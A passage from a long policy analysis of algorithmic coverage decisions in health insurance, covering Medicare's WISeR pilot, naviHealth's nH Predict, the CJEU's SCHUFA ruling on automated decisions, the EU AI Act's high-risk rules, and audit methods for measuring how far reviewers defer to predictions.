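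WISeR's records are easier to obtain than a private insurer's because the government runs the program. EFF used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain contracts, status reports and correspondence about the vendors' failures. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced another 800 pages in late October. The patients suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get comparable records.

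The Government Accountability Office concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before launching it, according to National Law Review. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to overturn WISeR. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS plans to add more services and to exempt doctors with a good record of compliance.

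### The case for consistency and cost control

Prior authorization can prevent waste and harm. CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. When CMS required approval for certain outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, spending on them fell by almost a third. It was $51 million in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for routine ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths.

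Spending on skin substitutes shows why CMS wanted to act. Medicare's average payment per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. These products accounted for 83 percent of traditional Medicare's spending on the services in the trial.

The volume of decisions is another argument for software. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026). If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 4,400 full-time employees. Software can approve obvious cases quickly and keep two reviewers from treating identical patients differently. CMS's 2024 memo lets insurers use software to keep decisions in line with published criteria.

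These are good reasons to have written criteria and software that helps staff apply them, but weaker reasons to judge a nurse by how closely her patients' stays match a prediction. An insurer that wants consistency can have a second clinician review a sample of her cases to check whether she applied the criteria correctly. That would catch stays that are too long without penalizing her for a patient who recovers slowly.

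### When a required review becomes a formality

Critics of WISeR told TechTarget that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to software, a tendency known as automation bias. EFF argued that a human reviewer protects patients only if the reviewer has enough time to evaluate the request and the authority to override the recommendation. Most of the rules above formally give reviewers that authority but do not guarantee them enough time.

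Regulators can act when nobody reviews the cases. KFF describes a federal case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without judging the medical necessity of each one. The administrator settled by paying into a fund for the affected patients. But naviHealth says its physicians already review each patient, so a rule that only requires a review would not resolve the naviHealth dispute. The pledge many insurers made in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization would not resolve it either.

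The table applies the 1 percent test to each rule.

| Rule | Would it prohibit the target? | Would it disclose the target? | Could it detect the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule and memo | Only if CMS treats the predicted date as an unpublished criterion | No | Possibly, from a pattern in when coverage ends |
| California's SB 1120 | Perhaps, if enforcing an output "supplants" the reviewer's decision | Perhaps, in the written policies | Yes, if the periodic review covers how staff use the tool |
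| Illinois's rule on who decides | No | No | No |
| Utah's disclosure rule | No | No, only the tool | No |
| Texas's inspection power | No | No | Yes, if the inspector asks about staff |
| Commissioners' bulletin | No | Only to a regulator who asks | Yes, if the regulator asks about staff |
| WISeR's safeguards | No | No | Only its effect on accuracy |

None of these rules clearly prohibits the target, because they regulate the software or the person who signs. The Senate investigators' proposal to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers would come closer to prohibiting it, but it is only a recommendation.

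Federal rules for coverage other than Medicare Advantage do address how insurers treat their staff. Medicaid regulations bar managed care plans from paying reviewers in ways that encourage them to deny, limit or discontinue medically necessary care. Under Affordable Care Act regulations, most private health plans may not base the hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal of claims staff on how likely they are to support denials.

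Even these rules might not prohibit naviHealth's reported target. The Medicaid rule covers pay, but the former coordinators mainly described discipline. The Affordable Care Act rule covers dismissal, but naviHealth could answer that its target measured days of care and that coordinators cannot deny coverage. A rule that prohibited such targets would have to cover pay, discipline, denials and referrals.

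The Medicaid rule applies to companies that conduct reviews as well as their employees. In WISeR, the federal government pays such companies for each refusal that stands. CMS can argue that it pays only for refusing care that Medicare does not cover, but that is true only if audits and appeals catch the refusals that were wrong.

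## SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

American rules on coverage denials mostly depend on who signs the denial. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, took a different approach in a case about credit scores. It held that a company can make an automated decision just by calculating a score, if another company relies heavily enough on that score in making the final decision.

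The SCHUFA ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The ruling does not apply to naviHealth's American patients, but it deals with the same defense, that a tool only informs the people who decide.

### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay what they owe. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each will behave as the others in the group did. nH Predict is based on a similar assumption about patients.

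In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

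OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in 2018 and lost. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

### How the Court reached its answer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

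*OQ v Land Hessen* was the Court's first chance to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", as Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* noted, because a company might escape the prohibition by having an employee approve whatever the software produced. The Court considered three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble includes a "measure" that affects someone. The Court concluded that this is broad enough to include calculating the probability that a person will repay a loan.
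2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

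The Court held that scoring falls under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Because the score itself counted as the decision, the bank employee's involvement could not make it less automated. The employee's role matters only to the third condition, which concerns how much the score affects the result.

The Court wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank, which might have had to, generally would not have known. The Court therefore refused to treat scoring as a mere "preparatory act", because companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

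The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. A German statute on scoring might have authorized what SCHUFA did, although the Wiesbaden court doubted this because the statute regulates how businesses use scores, not how agencies create them. The CJEU sent that question back to Wiesbaden. It also accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding about banks' behavior without testing it.

### What a human reviewer has to do

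When one company both runs the software and makes the decision, the usual dispute is whether its employees really took part in deciding. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result does not count as taking part.

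By this standard, Cigna's medical directors had the competence and formal authority, but they could not have considered the data at the speeds ProPublica reported. naviHealth's care coordinators study their patients, but if they risk their jobs by approving more days, a European regulator could reasonably doubt their authority to change the outcome.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similarly practical view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that this was not enough because the employees' part was little more than symbolic. It also noted that Uber had not shown what qualifications they had.

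### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU gave no percentage for when a bank "draws strongly" on a score, and its finding about banks does not settle whether every refusal meets that test. Take a hypothetical bank that receives 1,000 loan applications, 200 of them from people with low scores. It refuses 196 of those 200 and 240 of the other 800. A low score leads to refusal 98 percent of the time, which fits the Wiesbaden court's description, but low scorers make up only 45 percent of the people refused. A refused applicant with a high score would find it much harder to show that the bank had drawn strongly on that score.

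The 98 percent figure doesn't prove that loan officers relied on the score either, since they might have refused the same people without it. The Wiesbaden court found that a low score "leads" to refusal, which implies that the score causes the refusal, but the CJEU did not say how to prove this.

### The right to an explanation

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of her credit standing, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the contract would have cost only €10 a month and that her score was good.

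This case was about what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her, so the Court did not clarify what "draws strongly" means. It held that people can ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. A company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula. According to Mondaq, it must also explain any discrepancy between the real result and the one it reported to the customer, which matters when someone with a good score has been turned down. Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* adds that it may be appropriate to show how different data would have changed the result.

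SCHUFA had refused to give OQ these details, citing trade secrecy. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that cites trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Such an explanation might show a patient with a predicted 17-day stay that the estimate would have been 24 days if she had lived alone. That is far more than she would learn from Medicare's notices. But the right covers how a company uses personal data by automated means, and a coordinator's performance target is a management decision. So a company could probably explain the prediction fully without mentioning that it disciplines staff who depart from it.

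Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendments would make the article weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin once the European Parliament had settled its own. The wording the court interpreted in 2023 therefore still applied at that point.

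### The AI Act covers pricing but not claims

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. Companies that make or use AI systems for these purposes must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. One listed use is "risk assessment and pricing" for individuals in life and health insurance.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that risk assessment includes deciding whether to offer someone a policy and on what terms, and that pricing means setting premiums. Private long-term care insurance counts as health insurance. Car insurance is outside the category, so a program like Colossus would be too.

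Claims management is also outside the high-risk category. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, differs from assessing a customer's risk, even though it may affect what the customer receives. The law firm William Fry reads the draft the same way. An insurer's software would therefore be high-risk when it sets an 80-year-old's premium, but not when it helps decide whether to keep paying for her nursing home.

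This result is strange, because the Commission justifies the category by the serious consequences a badly designed system can have for people's lives and health. The draft is also somewhat inconsistent. It defines risk assessment as including decisions on whether to "deliver" insurance services, which could describe a continued-stay review, but its example on claims is explicit.

Public benefits are a separate high-risk category, and here the Commission is much stricter. The table compares some of the draft's examples and rules.

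| What the system does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a group's medical costs to set its health insurance premium | Yes | It sets prices |
| Checks whether a health insurance claim is valid | No | This is claims management |
| Calculates a credit score that an agency sends to a lender | Yes | The agency and the lender do not have to be the same company |
| Recommends to a public official whether someone should get unemployment benefits | Yes | It evaluates eligibility |
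| Assesses an application for public healthcare so that an official can decide whether to send it for closer examination | Yes | The assessment is a "decisive step", even though the official makes the referral |

The last example closely resembles a naviHealth coordinator's choice between approving a stay and referring it to a medical director. A private company can also fall under the public category if it does the work on a public authority's behalf. So the same tool could be high-risk in a public health system and unregulated in a private insurer's claims department.

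### Claiming that a system is only advisory

Even a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision. The maker must show that its system does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished.
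- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

The maker judges this for itself, and an advisory label could help its case. The maker might describe a prediction as background information, write in the manual that a clinician makes every decision, and claim that the system only does preparatory work. Classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the maker sets out in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. It therefore depends largely on the tool's formal role, and those documents would not normally cover a target that a customer's managers set later.

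The European Commission would limit this. A maker cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a person to be involved, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A system may be preparatory if it gives an official general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not if it produces a recommendation or evaluation for a specific case.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. This is probably the most important limit for insurance, because a system that predicts an individual's health from personal data profiles that person, however its maker describes it.

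Disclaimers also have limited value. In the companion chapter on general principles, the European Commission writes that a maker cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote them. A customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can take on the maker's legal duties. An insurer that turned an exempt planning aid into a quota for staff might take on those duties, but only if the new use were on the high-risk list, which does not include claims management.

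One example in the draft is relevant to adherence targets. A system that looks for unusual patterns in officials' past decisions may qualify for the exemption if it serves quality assurance and does not evaluate staff performance. The Commission evidently distinguishes checking decisions from evaluating the people who made them.

A maker that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can reclassify the system and fine a maker that misclassified it to avoid the rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*, but the May 2026 draft still includes it.

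### The dates after the 2026 amendments

None of this applies to insurers yet. The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July moved the date to December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, lists eight main changes, none of which alters the insurance category or the Article 6(3) exemption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the same date and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

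According to Orrick, the rules will apply to systems already on the market by December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An insurer could therefore buy a pricing tool in 2027 and use it unchanged for years without the rules applying to it.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give a final interpretation of the Act. The guidelines' treatment of claims could still change, because the Commission has yet to adopt the final version. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission has said it will do so by the end of 2026.

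### nH Predict under the SCHUFA test

EU law does not govern the naviHealth dispute, which involves American patients, companies and insurance. But suppose naviHealth had run the same operation in an EU country.

A predicted stay of 17 days could be a "decision" in the Court's broad sense, as a probability of repayment is. It would also be automated, because the software calculates the estimate even though a coordinator answers the questionnaire. A credit score is likewise still automated when a clerk types in the applicant's income. Predicting someone's health is one of the GDPR's examples of profiling.

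Dolores Millam's bill shows that the effect on patients can be severe, so the result would depend on whether the insurer draws strongly on the prediction when it decides to stop paying. The closest equivalent to the finding about German banks would be that coverage ends on or near the predicted date in almost all cases, including when the patient has not recovered.

The public evidence does not establish that the insurer relied on its algorithm's predictions as heavily as the banks in *OQ v Land Hessen* relied on credit scores. STAT's reporting on the 1 percent target and rejected extensions supports the comparison. The sworn statements that physicians review each patient individually count against it, as does the fact that a target for a coordinator's whole caseload allows some patients to stay longer. The best evidence would come from patients who, in the view of independent clinicians,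 still needed skilled care when their predicted date arrived. If coverage ended within a few days of that date for 95 of every 100 such patients, the insurer would closely resemble the banks. If it ended for only 30, the insurer would not. Personnel records could then help show whether staff were following the prediction or making similar mistakes on their own.

Three features of naviHealth's process would test the limits of the ruling.

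The prediction can affect a stay without the medical director seeing it, by influencing the review date and the coordinator's decision to refer the case. A loan officer, by contrast, normally sees the score. It is unclear whether an insurer "draws strongly" on a number that its final decision-maker never reads. The CJEU refers to the conduct of the company that receives the score, not of any one employee, and it was worried about companies dividing up a process to avoid the law. Both points favor looking at the insurer's process as a whole, but the Court did not have to decide this.

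The prediction may also matter mainly in borderline cases. An average across all patients would hide that, and the Court did not say which group to measure.

Finally, SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies. Humana and naviHealth are also separate, but UnitedHealth Group owns both the insurer and naviHealth, so the Court's concern about a gap in protection would matter less there. A European regulator might instead ask the older question of whether the coordinators and physicians had the authority, competence and information to disagree. The regulator could then reach the same result without defining "strongly".

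If the prediction did count as an automated decision, the insurer could keep using it only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the prediction relies on health data. The insurer would also have to let patients contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene, though that person might be another coordinator with the same 1 percent target.

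## Tests that would show whether the algorithm decides

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice could rely on a finding that German banks refuse nearly every applicant with a low score. Nobody has made an equivalent finding about naviHealth, and counting how often its staff agree with nH Predict would not be enough to make one. Suppose that coordinators in two departments choose a length of stay within two days of the prediction in 95 percent of cases. In the first department, they would have done so in 94 percent of cases without seeing the prediction, because the tool is accurate. In the second, they would have done so in only 70 percent. Staff defer to the prediction far more often in the second department, even though the agreement rates are identical.

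The 2023 Medicare Advantage rule leaves open how much independence a reviewer must have to override a model. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026) describes law professor Jennifer Oliva raising this question. Investigators can measure part of the answer. The tests below run roughly from those that detect pressure on staff to those that measure its effect on decisions.

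### What managers measure and punish

Performance goals, bonus plans and written warnings show what managers wanted. They are quick to read and can prove that an adherence target existed, but not that it changed anyone's decision, since staff may ignore a target that nobody enforces.

An investigator's findings also depend on whose records they read. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), UnitedHealth had produced evaluation and pay records only for medical directors until a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended the request to care coordinators. The 1 percent target that STAT reported applied to coordinators, so it might never have appeared in the medical directors' records.

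These records become much stronger evidence when an investigator matches them to individual decisions. naviHealth reportedly showed coordinators their results every month. If so, an investigator could determine whether each coordinator was over or under the target on the day she reviewed a patient. To use invented figures, suppose coordinators refer 20 of every 100 patients to a physician when they are under the target and 35 when they are over it. A coordinator's monthly results don't affect how fast her patients recover, so the difference would suggest that the target influenced referrals. The investigator would have to compare patients with similar conditions at the same point in their stays, because a coordinator who is over her target may have more patients who are close to going home.

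An insurer could defeat this test by setting the target in conversation or applying it only to teams. Staff interviews are then the main way to find the target.

### Review times and the direction of overrides

System logs can show when a reviewer opened each document and how long it stayed open. At Cigna, the volume of denials alone showed that physicians could not have read the files. In less extreme cases, an auditor needs the full range of times, because an average can hide a few careful reviews among hundreds of hasty ones. But an insurer that expects an audit can make reviewers keep each file open for ten minutes, whether or not they read it.

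The extra time a reviewer needs to disagree with the algorithm is harder to disguise. If an override requires a form and a call to a supervisor, the logs should show how much time each one adds, and whether a reviewer with a full caseload could have spared it.

An investigator should count overrides that lengthen stays separately from those that shorten them. Because naviHealth's benchmark came from efficient facilities, patients elsewhere should often need longer than predicted. If coordinators often shorten stays but rarely extend them, they are treating the prediction as a maximum. The same count can also support an insurer's claim that its algorithm is advisory. At Farmers, most departures from the Colossus range raised the payment.

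Staff can hide overrides by running the tool again. If a coordinator enters a lower mobility score on day 10 and the software adds a week to its estimate, the extra week no longer looks like an override. The new score may be accurate, so the insurer should keep every version of the estimate, with the time and reason for each change.

### Coverage that ends on the predicted date

A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only" (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*). If staff treat them that way, coverage end dates should be scattered before and after the predicted dates.

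To check this, an analyst counts how many patients lose coverage on each day before and after their predicted date, and on the date itself. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, about 40 lose coverage on each of the five days before and after the predicted date, but 160 lose it on the date itself. An accurate tool would produce a broad hump around the predicted date, because people with the same injury recover at different speeds. A spike of about 120 extra patients on a single day looks more like the result of an administrative deadline.

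But the deadline may have nothing to do with the algorithm. In traditional Medicare, patients pay nothing for the first 20 days in a skilled nursing facility and more than $150 a day from day 21. According to *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities*, this copayment produces a large increase in discharges on day 20. Medicare Advantage plans can set their own copayments, so an analyst would need each plan's schedule. Weekly reviews can also produce clusters of discharges on days 7, 14 and 21.

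Comparing patients with different predictions can separate these causes. A spike caused by the prediction falls on day 12 for patients with a predicted stay of 12 days and on day 27 for those with a predicted stay of 27 days. A spike caused by the copayment falls on day 20 in both groups.

The analyst should use the date coverage ended rather than the discharge date, since some patients stay on at their own expense, and should use the original prediction, not a revised one. An insurer could blur a spike by ending coverage a day or two before or after the predicted date, but it would have to tell staff to do so or program the review schedule that way.

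A spike may also reflect good planning. If a coordinator gives the family a date on the first visit, the family may arrange a wheelchair and a home nurse for that day. An investigator would therefore want to know how many of the patients in the spike could safely go home.

### Before and after the tool arrives

A change after an insurer adopts a tool is better evidence than a pattern at one moment, if there is a way to estimate what would have happened without the tool. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) illustrates the usual method, difference-in-differences. The researchers compared hospital units that used a prediction tool with similar units that did not, from January 15 to April 15 in three successive years. They subtracted the change in average stay in the comparison units from the change in the units with the tool, and estimated that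 the tool had shortened the average stay by 0.67 days.

The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption would be hard to defend for UnitedHealthcare, which began using nH Predict in July 2019, less than a year before the pandemic disrupted nursing homes.

Traditional Medicare would be a poor comparison group for naviHealth. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, which covers 7.3 million people, links private plans in general to fewer days of post-acute care, similar death rates and slightly better recovery of function. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, put the difference at six days in nursing facilities, or about 17 percent. An analyst who compared naviHealth's patients with those in traditional Medicare could therefore attribute these differences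 to the algorithm, even though Medicare Advantage plans show them without it.

Other Medicare Advantage plans are more suitable, but plans without any such tool may be hard to find. Ross and Herman reported that Elevance, Cigna and CVS Health had all bought similar prediction businesses.

Two changes inside naviHealth might be better tests than its arrival at an insurer. Between 2022 and 2023, the reported target fell from 3 percent to 1 percent, while the tool and the type of staff stayed broadly the same. If coverage began to end closer to the predicted dates, the target would be a likely cause, although naviHealth may also have changed how it counted short stays. In May 2023, according to the company's sworn account, reviewers stopped running nH Predict for prior authorization. Monthly referral and denial rates before and after that change would show what happened when reviewers worked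 without the prediction. The comparison would have to end by early November 2023, when managers gave those reviewers more discretion.

### The published study of naviHealth's effects

In *The AIgorithm That Said No*, Chuck Dinerstein (2026), a physician who writes for the American Council on Science and Health, describes a peer-reviewed study of nH Predict's effects. He reports that the study found a 13 percent reduction in post-acute care, mostly because long stays in nursing facilities became shorter. Patients were about as likely as before to enter a facility, but the share of stays longer than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56 percent, which implies a drop from about 12.7 percent to 5.6 percent.

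Deaths and hospital readmissions did not increase, and Dinerstein concluded that algorithms used in this way can reduce "relatively low-value care". The reduction was greater in for-profit facilities, which Dinerstein interprets as a sign that the algorithm detected stays that facilities had prolonged for financial reasons.

This is the best evidence so far that naviHealth's shorter stays were often harmless. The company's own white paper had reported similar results, but without a comparison group. Still, deaths and readmissions are crude measures. They would not capture a woman who goes home unable to climb her stairs or use the bathroom alone, or a family that paid $40,000 to keep a relative in the facility.

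Dinerstein attributes the reduction to the algorithm, but the results he describes do not isolate its effect. An insurer that hires naviHealth also gets care coordinators, medical directors, regular reviews, and perhaps staff targets. Nurses who visited patients every week and questioned long stays might have achieved much the same reduction without a prediction. To measure the prediction's own effect, a researcher would have to compare coordinators who saw it with others who did the same job without it. Dinerstein does not describe the study's comparison group or funding, both of which affect how much weight the study deserves.

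If patients entered facilities as often as before but left sooner, this suggests that the important decisions came during the stay, when coordinators set review dates and referred cases.

### Blind review of closed files

An auditor can measure deference by giving some reviewers old cases without the prediction and others comparable cases with it. For the first group, the auditor removes the nH Predict report, the original decision and everything that happened later. Both groups are asked how much longer the patient needed care. The auditor assigns cases at random, because otherwise one group might get easier ones.

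Suppose that reviewers who see the output agree with it in 95 percent of cases, and reviewers who do not see it reach the same answer in 70 percent. In 100 cases, the second group disagrees with the tool 30 times and the first group only five times. The share of would-be disagreements that vanish is:

(95 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 25 / 30, or about 83 percent

In the accurate department described earlier, where blind agreement was 94 percent, the same formula gives 1 / 6, or about 17 percent. The two departments had identical agreement rates, but the degree to which the output suppressed disagreement differed fivefold.

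A moderate sample is enough to detect an effect this large. With 200 cases in each group, the margin of error around the 83 percent estimate would run from about 68 to 91 percent.

The formula measures influence but not who was right. Reviewers may have changed their minds because the tool alerted them to something they had missed. An independent panel could settle this by reviewing the cases where the two groups disagreed, also without seeing the prediction. If the panel mostly agreed with the reviewers who had not seen the prediction, the deference was harmful.

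The direction of the disagreements also matters. Suppose that 24 of the 30 blind disagreements favored a longer stay and six favored a shorter one. When reviewers see the output, five disagreements remain, one favoring a longer stay and four favoring a shorter one. Showing reviewers the output has eliminated 96 percent of the disagreements that favored a longer stay but only a third of those that favored a shorter one.

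Blinding can fail in ways that are easy to miss. A nurse's note may mention the software's tentative discharge date. The coordinator may also have collected less evidence for patients she expected to leave, so the file makes a short stay look reasonable.

The test could also understate the tool's influence on experienced staff. After years of seeing the tool give 17 days for a broken shoulder, a coordinator may think of 17 days without looking at the screen, so her blind decisions would agree with the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about how to design experiments for people who use an algorithm repeatedly. A naviHealth audit could address this problem by adding clinicians who have never used nH Predict.

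### Changing the prediction on the screen

In the most informative test, every reviewer sees a prediction but the auditor varies it at random. Take closed files in which the original estimate was 17 days. One reviewer sees 14, another sees 17 and a third sees 20, while the medical record stays the same. The auditor then fits a line:

decided days = a + b × displayed days

The slope, *b*, shows how many days the decision moves when the displayed prediction moves by one.

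| Displayed prediction | Average decision if reviewers ignore it | If it partly influences them | If they follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 20.0 | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| 17 days | 20.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| 20 days | 20.0 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Slope | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

A slope of 0.6 means that a patient loses 0.6 days of care for each day the software takes off its estimate, even if the patient's health is the same. Reviewers who always add three days to the prediction have a slope of 1. They override the tool in every case, but its prediction still determines the result, and a count of overrides would not show this.

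The auditor should also examine each reviewer's decisions separately, because an average slope of 0.6 could mean that every reviewer moves partway toward the prediction, or that 60 percent of them follow it exactly and the others ignore it. If reviewers cut stays when the screen shows 14 days but do not extend them when it shows 20, the prediction works as a maximum.

If individual decisions typically vary by about eight days for other reasons, a sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.37. That would be enough to distinguish 0.6 from zero, but not from 0.9. Quadrupling the number of decisions would halve the margin.

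Random variation is essential because sicker patients get longer predictions and also need longer stays, so in ordinary records the slope could be close to 1 even if nobody looked at the predictions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) give an example from college admissions in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. They built two equally defensible models that predicted whether a selective US university would admit an applicant, and scored each person from 1 to 10. The models' scores differed for 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants, by about two points on average. They then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

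Showing an applicant's higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0 to 4.4 percent. The margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the difference could be random. The officers were clearly not following the score mechanically, even though admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, a pattern that could easily have been mistaken for deference. The experiment cannot rule out a modest influence, since an extra 1.1 points would mean about a quarter more admissions.

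This result supports insurers' general claim that experts can use a score without deferring to it. The university did not use the scores as cutoffs, and Lee and colleagues describe no target for matching them. The system was formally advisory and appears to have been advisory in practice.

Their method also avoids an ethical problem. An insurer could not ethically show staff false predictions for patients whose coverage was still undecided. But it could randomly choose which of two equally accurate versions of the tool staff saw, without knowingly giving any patient the worse estimate. Testing on closed files would be safer still, but reviewers would know that their answers would not affect coverage.

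A version of this test for naviHealth should ask coordinators when they would schedule the next review and whether they would approve more days or refer the case. Testing only the physicians, who may not see nH Predict at all, could produce a slope of zero even if the prediction affects what the coordinators do.

### Do incentives change how people use advice?

Lee and colleagues' review of earlier research suggests that reviewers' responses depend heavily on the setting. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screening calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed risk score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

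The hotline result matters for naviHealth because it shows that requiring approval to depart from a recommendation does not necessarily turn the recommendation into an order. Adjusters at Farmers also went above the Colossus range despite such a requirement. The requirement's effect probably depends on how often supervisors refuse and what happens to people who keep asking.

Studies of judges have also had mixed results. Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial and found that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores influenced sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time.

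As Lee and colleagues describe them, none of these studies randomly gave some reviewers a target for matching the tool, so they cannot show how much of the reported behavior at naviHealth came from the target and how much from ordinary trust in software. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) examines what participants in these experiments stand to gain, but a small payment in a laboratory is very different from the threat of losing a job.

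An auditor could fill this gap by running the displayed-prediction test under two conditions. Half of the coordinators would work as usual, with their variance from the prediction counting toward their evaluations. The other half would have a written promise that nobody would measure their variance. If the slope were 0.7 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, the target would account for 0.5 of the first group's slope. Removing the target would then help far more than retraining staff or improving the model. If the slope were 0.7 in both groups, coordinators would be deferring for some other reason, such as habit or lack of time.

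### Who could run the tests

No organization is well placed to run every test. Insurers have the data but little reason to publish results that reflect badly on them. Regulators can demand records, as the examiners of Allstate did, but seldom run experiments.

| Test | Who could run it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and discipline records | Court expert or regulator | Goals, ratings, warnings, managers' messages and interviews |
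| Review times | Insurer or regulator | Logs of each document opened, and reviewers' working hours |
| Overrides by direction | Insurer or regulator | Every version of the prediction, and each decision |
| Clustering at the predicted date | CMS | Predicted dates, coverage end dates and copayment schedules |
| Before-and-after comparison | CMS or academic researchers | Adoption dates, claims data and a suitable comparison group |
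| Blind review | Independent auditor | Redacted files and clinicians who do not work for the insurer |
| Varied predictions | Independent auditor with the insurer's cooperation | Closed files, a copy of the reviewers' screen and the insurer's own staff |

The patients suing UnitedHealth probably could not make its coordinators take part in an experiment. Their expert could recruit outside nurses, but those nurses would not answer to naviHealth managers. The expert would therefore do better to use the records that the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce. None of these tests requires the source code, which the court denied the plaintiffs.

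CMS could run the clustering test across the whole market, but it would need the predicted and actual coverage end dates for each stay, in addition to the data on individual requests that HHS OIG wants it to collect.

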